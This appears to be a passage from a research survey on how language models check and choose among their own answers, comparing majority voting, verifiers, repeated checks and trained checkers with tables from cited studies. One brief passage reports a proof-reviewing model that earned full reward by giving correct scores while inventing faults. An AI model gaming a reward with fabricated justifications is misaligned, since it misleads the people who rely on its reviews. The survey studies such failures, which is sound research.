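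*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (Korman, 2026) shows where voting fails. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, wrote 32 answers to each question from GSM8K and from Countdown, a game of combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target that varies. Korman kept only the questions with both correct and wrong answers, since on the others any choice gives the same result, and split these questions by whether the correct answers were a minority.

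| Questions | Number | Random candidate | Majority vote | Trained verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, correct minority | 1,387 | 19.6% | 38.8% | 92.9% |
| Countdown, correct majority | 2,096 | 81.6% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| GSM8K, correct minority | 141 | 21.7% | 19.3% | 38.3% |
| GSM8K, correct majority | 331 | 84.8% | 99.7% | 92.7% |

Choosing the most common answer by vote almost never fails when most of the answers are correct. When correct answers were a minority, the vote did twice as well as a random choice on Countdown, although Korman writes that it can do no better than random in such cases. The wrong answers on Countdown were probably scattered, which left the correct one as the most common. On GSM8K, the vote did slightly worse than a random choice, so the wrong answers there must have agreed with each other more often.

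The verifier in the table is a separately trained copy of the model, so its results don't show how well Qwen3-0.6B would judge its own answers from a prompt. They do show that a check improves on voting only if it gains more questions where correct answers are a minority than it loses where they are a majority. On GSM8K, the verifier gained about 27 questions and lost about 23, an overall advantage that could be due to chance. When correct answers are a majority, passing over them loses a question that voting would have got right, and there were more than twice as many of these questions as ones where correct answers were a minority.

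*From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) describes the same trade-off in workflow planning. A verifier given the specifications of the available tools could overrule the majority by choosing another of the top three candidates. It corrected some wrong majorities but overturned more correct ones. Allowing it to overrule only narrow majorities removed much of the harm but brought no reliable gain. The vote-margin limit that worked best in hindsight added four correct cases, which could be due to chance. When the researchers set the limit using the other runs, the verifier lost one correct case.

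The gap between voting accuracy and coverage doesn't reliably predict how much a verifier will help. In the video experiments of *Selecting or Solving?*, the two were only weakly related. On one set of questions, the gap was only about 11 points, yet the verifier improved on voting by 9.4 points.

### What causes the shortfall?

No published study seems to have measured what share of the shortfall comes from false rejection, but for simple schemes that share can be calculated from the two error rates.

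Suppose that a check gives a verdict on each of *n* candidates, and the system returns a random accepted one, or nothing if it accepts none. The system can miss a covered question in two ways. The check may reject every correct candidate, or it may accept at least one but also accept a wrong candidate, which the system then returns. With *p* as the chance that a sample is correct and *t* as the share of correct samples accepted, the chances are:

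at least one correct candidate: 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

at least one correct candidate that the check accepts: 1 − (1 − *tp*)ⁿ

The difference between them is the loss from rejecting every correct candidate. The rest of the shortfall comes from questions where a wrong candidate beat an accepted correct one. Iyengar proves that this remainder can't exceed *n* times the false acceptance rate.

The table applies the formulas to five candidates per question, with 40% of samples correct on every question, which gives 92% coverage. It includes the lenient and strict checks from earlier, along with two sets of measured error rates. All figures are percentages of questions.

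| Check | Returned a correct answer | Rejected every correct candidate | Returned a wrong one although a correct one passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (accepts 90% of correct, 50% of wrong) | 54 | 3 | 35 |
| Strict (accepts 50% of correct, 10% of wrong) | 60 | 25 | 7 |
| Six image models, average rates on medical questions | 43 | 6 | 43 |
| GPT-4, rates for graph colouring | 8 | 84 | less than 1 |

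The lenient and strict checks leave similar shortfalls, 38 and 32 points, for nearly opposite reasons. Most of the self-checks described earlier accept many wrong answers and reject few correct ones, so false rejection probably accounts for a minor part of their shortfall. In tasks such as graph colouring, it could account for almost all of the shortfall.

The last two columns don't completely separate the two errors, because rejecting some of the correct candidates also makes the system more likely to return a wrong one that passed. If the strict check stopped rejecting correct answers but still accepted 10% of wrong ones, its accuracy would rise 23 points, from 60% to 83%. If it instead stopped accepting wrong answers, accuracy would rise 7 points, to 67%. Fixing both would add 32 points, of which false rejection accounts for 23 if it is fixed first and 25 if it is fixed second.

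The GSM8K experiment with flipped verdicts allows a rough estimate from real samples. With 10% of verdicts flipped, the shortfall was 24 points. If the flips were independent, the check rejected every correct sample on at most 10% of the covered questions, or about 8 points. It would reach that limit only if every covered question had just one correct sample. The average was nearly seven in 32, so the true figure must be much lower. Most of the shortfall came from wrong answers that passed, even though the check was as likely to reject a correct answer as to pass a wrong one.

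A system that returns the highest-scoring candidate can miss a correct answer without rejecting it. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, only one of 16 programs was correct. Qwen3-4B-Instruct gave it 8 out of 10 but gave a wrong program 10. With a pass mark of 8 or lower, the correct program would not have been falsely rejected. In an example from the previous section, the system missed a correct answer because 12 programs tied for the top mark.

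In another experiment by Singh and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each of 300 real software issues from SWE-bench Lite, then judged them from the issue description and the patches alone. Returning the first patch resolved 79 issues, scoring each patch separately and returning the highest-scoring one resolved 85, and comparing patches in pairs resolved 100. Because the candidates were the same, separate scoring must have missed a correct patch on at least 15 issues. We can't tell from the totals how often a correct patch tied with a wrong one and how often a wrong patch scored higher.

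Evidence from stronger models also suggests that accepting mistakes is the larger problem when a model checks its own work. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested how well models judge individual steps in solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions, compared with 85.1% in GPT-5's, but it was worse at catching wrong steps in its own solutions than in other models'. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that models favour solutions that resemble their own. However, rejecting about 7% of correct steps could still lead a model to reject many long correct solutions, as in the step-by-step example.

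Published analyses of failed selections usually only separate questions with no correct candidate from those where the method passed over one. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), for instance, makes this distinction. Its method compares candidates in pairs, with several verifiers voting on each pair, and some of its selection failures came from narrow votes for the wrong candidate. None of its failures counts as a false rejection, because the method does not judge each candidate separately.

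If a scheme does give verdicts, an experimenter could measure the share directly by recording the verdict on every candidate, changing each false rejection to an acceptance, and rerunning the selection on the same candidates. The rise in accuracy would equal the accuracy lost to false rejection. Changing each false acceptance to a rejection instead would measure the accuracy lost to false acceptance.

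## What reduces false rejection without letting more wrong answers through?

A more lenient threshold also lets more wrong answers through, so a remedy has to make the model better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The clearest sign of this improvement is that one error rate falls without the other rising.

### Repeating the check

A model that judges the same answer several times at a temperature above 0 may give different verdicts. Combining the verdicts reduces random errors but doesn't correct an error that the model makes every time.

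Suppose a check rejects 30% of correct answers. In one case, every correct answer has a 30% chance of rejection each time the model checks it. In the other, the model always rejects 20% of the correct answers, perhaps because it misreads their notation, and rejects each of the rest 12.5% of the time at random.

| Correct answers rejected by | Random errors only | Some errors repeated every time |
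|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 30% | 30% |
| A majority of nine verdicts | 10% | 20% |
| A majority of very many verdicts | 0% | 20% |

A majority vote over verdicts also discards how many checks each candidate passed, so the average verdict is a better score for choosing among candidates. Suppose a correct candidate passes 90% of its checks and a wrong one passes 60%. A majority of nine verdicts nearly always accepts the correct candidate, but it also accepts the wrong one 73% of the time. If the system picks at random when both candidates get the same majority verdict, it returns the correct one 63% of the time, slightly less than the 65% it gets with one verdict on each. Choosing the candidate that passed more of its nine checks raises this to 94%.

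Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* that a small vote added little accuracy. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 4 and 27 billion parameters, judged solutions to 60 MATH problems and 60 Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each person either always lies or always tells the truth. They tested four prompts with each model on each set. A majority of three verdicts was at most 1.7 percentage points (one solution in 60) more accurate than a single verdict. If a model that is right 75% of the time made its errors independently, a majority of three would be right 84% of the time. Most of the errors must therefore have recurred from one check to the next.

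Changing the prompt had a much larger effect on the puzzles. Assuming the larger model judged the same solutions with every prompt, only one set of counts fits the published precision and accuracy of its majority verdicts.

| Prompt | Correct solutions rejected | Wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Written for these puzzles | 13 of 43 | 5 of 17 |
| First general prompt | 1 of 43 | 4 of 17 |
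| Second general prompt | 3 of 43 | 12 of 17 |
| Third general prompt | 7 of 43 | 9 of 17 |

The first general prompt led to 12 fewer false rejections than the prompt written for the puzzles, without increasing the number of wrong solutions accepted. But a different prompt worked best for the smaller model, so the result supports testing several prompts rather than adopting this one.

In their main experiments, Qi and colleagues used a stricter vote. The model wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and judged each one 16 times. If at least 60% of the verdicts on a solution agreed, that verdict became its label. Otherwise, Qi and colleagues discarded the solution. Requiring more agreement made the remaining labels more accurate, partly because it left out unclear cases. They were using the labels to train the model, so they could leave some solutions out. A system choosing an answer for a user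 can't always do that, because an unclear candidate may be the only correct one.

### Two hundred answers with fifty checks each

The best evidence that a model can choose well among its own answers comes from a study that used many more checks. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, wrote 200 answers to each question and checked each answer 50 times. In each check, the model rewrote the answer as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, looked for errors and gave a yes-or-no verdict. The method returned the answer with the highest share of acceptances. If the top three scored within 5% of each other and disagreed on the final answer, the model compared them in pairs, 100 times per pair, and the method returned the one with the most wins.

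The table gives the number of questions answered correctly. LiveBench is a collection of mathematics and reasoning tasks.

| Questions | One answer | Majority vote | Highest score | Highest score, with comparisons | At least one of 200 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15) | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 457 | 467 | 495 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 125 | 135 | 164 |
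| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 94 | 97 | 137 |

The full method answered 707 of the 855 questions correctly, 50 more than the majority vote. It closed 46% to 70% of the gap between single-answer accuracy and coverage, while the vote closed 16% to 49%. Voting over 1,000 answers instead of 200 barely improved the vote's accuracy, so too few samples doesn't explain its lower score. Each figure comes from a single run, and the gain on MATH is only seven questions. Without the comparisons, the method did slightly worse than the vote on MATH, where the top three candidates passed nearly 90% of their checks on average, so their scores hardly distinguished them.

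Checking can identify a correct answer that a majority vote misses. On one AIME question, only one of the 200 answers was correct, and it passed 98% of its checks. The best-scoring wrong answer passed 76%. A majority vote returned a different wrong answer, which appeared 124 times and passed 36% of its checks.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the rewriting separately on 1,200 labelled answers. They set the threshold so that the check would reject correct answers about as often as it accepted wrong ones, which makes it easier to see whether rewriting helps the check tell them apart. They call a rejected correct answer a "false positive". On MATH, rewriting reduced the share of correct answers rejected from 16% to 14% and the share of wrong answers accepted from 18% to 17%. On AIME, these rates fell from 11% and 12% to 7% each. Rewriting therefore did help the check tell correct answers from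 wrong ones, but the change on MATH is small and the AIME answers belong to only six questions.

Drawing more samples also improved the model's accuracy in choosing among candidates on questions with at least one correct candidate, even though the larger pool contained more wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a larger pool being more likely to contain a correct solution written clearly enough to pass. The method needs only one correct candidate to score well, so a larger pool makes false rejections less harmful without improving the check itself.

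Zhao and colleagues estimate that the full procedure generates about 130 million tokens per AIME question, which would have cost $650 at the prices of the time. For the other three sets, they first checked each answer ten times and dropped those that passed fewer than two checks, along with surplus copies of common answers. This cut the estimate to $200. The risk of losing a correct answer this way is small, since one that passes half of its checks has about a 1% chance of passing fewer than two out of ten.

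Using the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash as the checker reduced the cost to $12 but lost most of the benefit. With Flash checking, the method answered 666 questions correctly, nine more than the vote, and it did worse than the vote on MATH. The gains may also be smaller for newer models that check their work while solving, if Lu and colleagues are right that such models have already caught the errors they can recognise.

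### Checking the alleged fault

Many false rejections depend on a specific claim, such as GPT-4's claim that two points of a graph were linked when they were not. A second pass can check the claim against the question and the answer, and dismiss it if it is false. This should be easier than searching a whole solution for faults.

The second pass examines only rejected answers, so it can turn rejections into acceptances but not the reverse. The strict check from earlier accepts 50% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Suppose a second pass dismisses 60% of the objections to correct answers and 10% of the objections to wrong ones. Together, the two passes accept 80% of correct answers and 19% of wrong ones. If 40% of samples are correct and the model keeps its last attempt, accuracy with five attempts rises from 65.9% to 70.3%, but accuracy with unlimited attempts falls from 76.9% to 73.7%.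 To raise accuracy with unlimited attempts, the second pass would have to dismiss objections to correct answers more than nine times as often as objections to wrong ones.

A second pass can also let wrong answers through by correctly dismissing false objections, because a model may reject a wrong answer for a false reason. In Liu, Rao and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini rejected 131 wrong AIME answers with the strict prompt but identified the real error in only 38. A perfect second pass would dismiss the other 93 objections, as well as all eight objections to correct answers. If every dismissal led to acceptance, the model would accept all 27 correct answers and 135 of the 173 wrong ones. The ratio of the acceptance rate for correct answers to the rate for wrong answers would fall from 2.9 to 1.3. Checking the answer again after dismissing an objection would be safer than accepting it at once.

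Adding a second pass to check each review has had modest measured effects. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to review proofs, at first rewarding it for giving the same scores as human experts. But the model could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right low score and inventing the faults. They therefore trained a second model to rate how accurate and justified each review was, which they call "meta-verification", and multiplied the reward by this rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same.

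The explanations improved but the verdicts didn't. Even the improvement in the explanations is uncertain, because the same kind of model supplied both the reward and the ratings.

Shao and colleagues also used meta-verification to label new proofs for training. They had the model review each proof several times and counted an objection only if most of several follow-up checks confirmed it. They say the labels agreed well with experts' judgments but give no error rates.

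*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a system in which a model writes a solution to an olympiad problem and then a report of the solution's faults. An optional second pass deletes mistaken items from the report before the model revises the solution. With each of three models, the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The same models scored between 21% and 38% when they chose the best of 32 solutions. These results can't show whether the second pass reduced false rejections, because the system also rewrites its solutions many times and Huang and Yang did not measure the second pass separately.

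### Rejecting a proof after any objection

Some systems reject a proof if it fails any one of several checks. Samanta and colleagues found their highest false rejection rate with this rule. If a correct proof passes each check 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it passes all the checks 54% of the time when there are 12 and only 4% of the time when there are 64.

Huang and Yang's system accepts a solution only after it passes five checks, and Shao and colleagues' search stops early only when a proof passes all 64 checks. A false rejection in Shao and colleagues' search mostly just adds computation, because the search ranks proofs by their average score and a proof that fails a few checks can stay near the top.

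In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested such a rule on olympiad-level proofs graded by experts. The model checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and rejects the proof at the first objection. The table gives results for GPT-5-mini on 300 proofs. The single check's false acceptance rate is calculated from its published balanced score.

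| Rule | Correct proofs rejected | Flawed proofs accepted | *t*/*f* | *d*′ | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 7.7% | 32% | 2.8 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Any objection in up to seven checks | 14.3% | 15.8% | 5.4 | 2.1 | 0.0 |

The rule nearly doubled false rejections and halved false acceptances. Discrimination rose a little, but most of the change came from a stricter threshold. The rule could still improve selection when the model has many attempts, since *t*/*f* almost doubled. On the same proofs, taking a majority of the verdicts made almost no difference.

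Some of the apparent false rejections came from errors in the experts' grading. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that GPT-5-mini had rejected but the official graders had accepted. They judged that ten contained a serious error the graders had missed, six had minor faults, and only four had been rejected without good reason. For Qwen3-30B, a smaller open-weight model, 18 of 20 rejections were unfounded. They did not report a similar review of the proofs that the models accepted, so the corrected error rates remain unknown.

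Checking a solution in parts doesn't always help. When Zhao and colleagues had Gemini check pieces of an answer in separate conversations, both error rates rose, to 19% and 23% on MATH. Huang and colleagues gave the model the whole proof each time and asked it to focus on one part, which may have prevented some mistaken objections.

### Training the checker

Training can directly improve a model's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) builds on the observation that a model finds errors in a solution more easily when it can compare the solution with a correct one. The paper uses Qwen3-8B as both teacher and student. The teacher receives the question, an attempted solution and a reference solution, while the student receives the same input without the reference solution.

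The student wrote a verdict and an explanation, and training moved its probabilities for each next token closer to the teacher's. Training also rewarded the student for correct verdicts. Afterward, the student no longer needed reference solutions.

Wu and Raghunathan tested the trained checker on difficult mathematics problems, with up to 20 rounds of checking and rewriting. On problems that Qwen3-8B solved less than 20% of the time, final accuracy was 27.4% with the trained checker and 20.6% with the untrained one. On problems that Qwen3-8B had failed in all 32 trial attempts, the trained checker raised accuracy to 5.5%, up to twice the figure for the untrained one. The effect was much larger on science questions, where accuracy rose from 2.1% to 21.0% on the hardest set and from 11.4% to 42.4% on the next hardest.

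Both the verdicts and the explanations improved after training. When the trained and untrained checkers accepted the same share of solutions, the solutions the trained one accepted were three to five times as likely to be correct, so a shift in the threshold can't explain the difference. But the trained checker's advice also improved the solutions it later judged, which may account for some of the difference. To test the explanations alone, Wu and Raghunathan replaced every verdict with the true one. The untrained model's explanations then raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points over a message that said only that the solution seemed wrong, and the trained model's explanations added another 3.2 points.

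A test without rewriting is more relevant to selection. Wu and Raghunathan drew several independent solutions and returned one that the checker accepted, or a random one if it accepted none. The trained checker did better than the untrained one with all three versions of the model that wrote the solutions. This is good evidence that training improved the verdicts, but without separate error rates we can't tell whether the checker rejected fewer correct answers or only rejected more wrong ones.

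Simpler training methods worked less well. Rewarding correct verdicts alone helped only slightly, and having the student copy reviews written by the teacher didn't help. Wu and Raghunathan also tried a reward like Shao and colleagues', with GPT-5.2 rating the explanations, but it had little effect.

Qi and colleagues report how often a trained model rejects correct solutions and how often it accepts wrong ones. They trained Gemma 3 4B to prefer solutions it had labelled correct over those it had labelled wrong, then had it judge 50 correct and 50 wrong solutions to Knights and Knaves puzzles.

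| Model | Correct solutions rejected, before and after | Wrong solutions accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 24, 19 | 21, 9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 34, 32 | 15, 11 |

Both types of error fell in both models, although the training taught them to write solutions rather than judge them. Only the drop from 21 to 9 is too large to attribute easily to chance. The puzzles also came from the training set, so the improvement might be smaller on new puzzles.

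### Using labelled questions to set the threshold

Someone who can't train a model can still measure the rates of false rejection and false acceptance on questions with known answers. The candidates should come from the same model and prompt that the final system will use, because error rates on answers from other sources can be very different. With 100 correct candidates, a measured false rejection rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and more if the candidates belong to only a few questions. Zhao and colleagues used labelled answers to compare prompts, and one can use the same labels to test whether a verifier from another model family would do better.

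The threshold for accepting a candidate should depend on how many candidates the model will draw. One way to set it is to record the share of checks that each labelled candidate passes, then repeatedly draw the planned number of candidates for each question and apply the selection rule at several thresholds. The threshold that returns the most correct answers should then be tested on questions that weren't used to choose it. Simulating whole questions also accounts for false rejections that are concentrated on a few questions, which average error rates would hide.

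In Iyengar's experiment with software patches, the best threshold depended on the number of patches, which supports this principle. But the experiment used a separate verifier, so it doesn't show how much a model would gain when checking its own answers.

The system also needs a rule for when no candidate passes. Returning the majority answer takes no extra computation, but no published experiment seems to have compared it with the alternatives. Lu and colleagues kept the last attempt, Wu and Raghunathan returned a random candidate, and Iyengar returned nothing.

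Whether the most common answer is a better fallback than a random candidate depends on how often the wrong answers agree. Suppose a model draws five candidates, 40% of its samples are correct, and the strict check rejects all five on 22% of questions. Returning a random candidate in those cases gives 66% accuracy overall. Returning the most common answer gives about 71% if the wrong answers are all different, but 63% if they are all the same. Testing both rules on the labelled questions can show which works better for a particular model and task.
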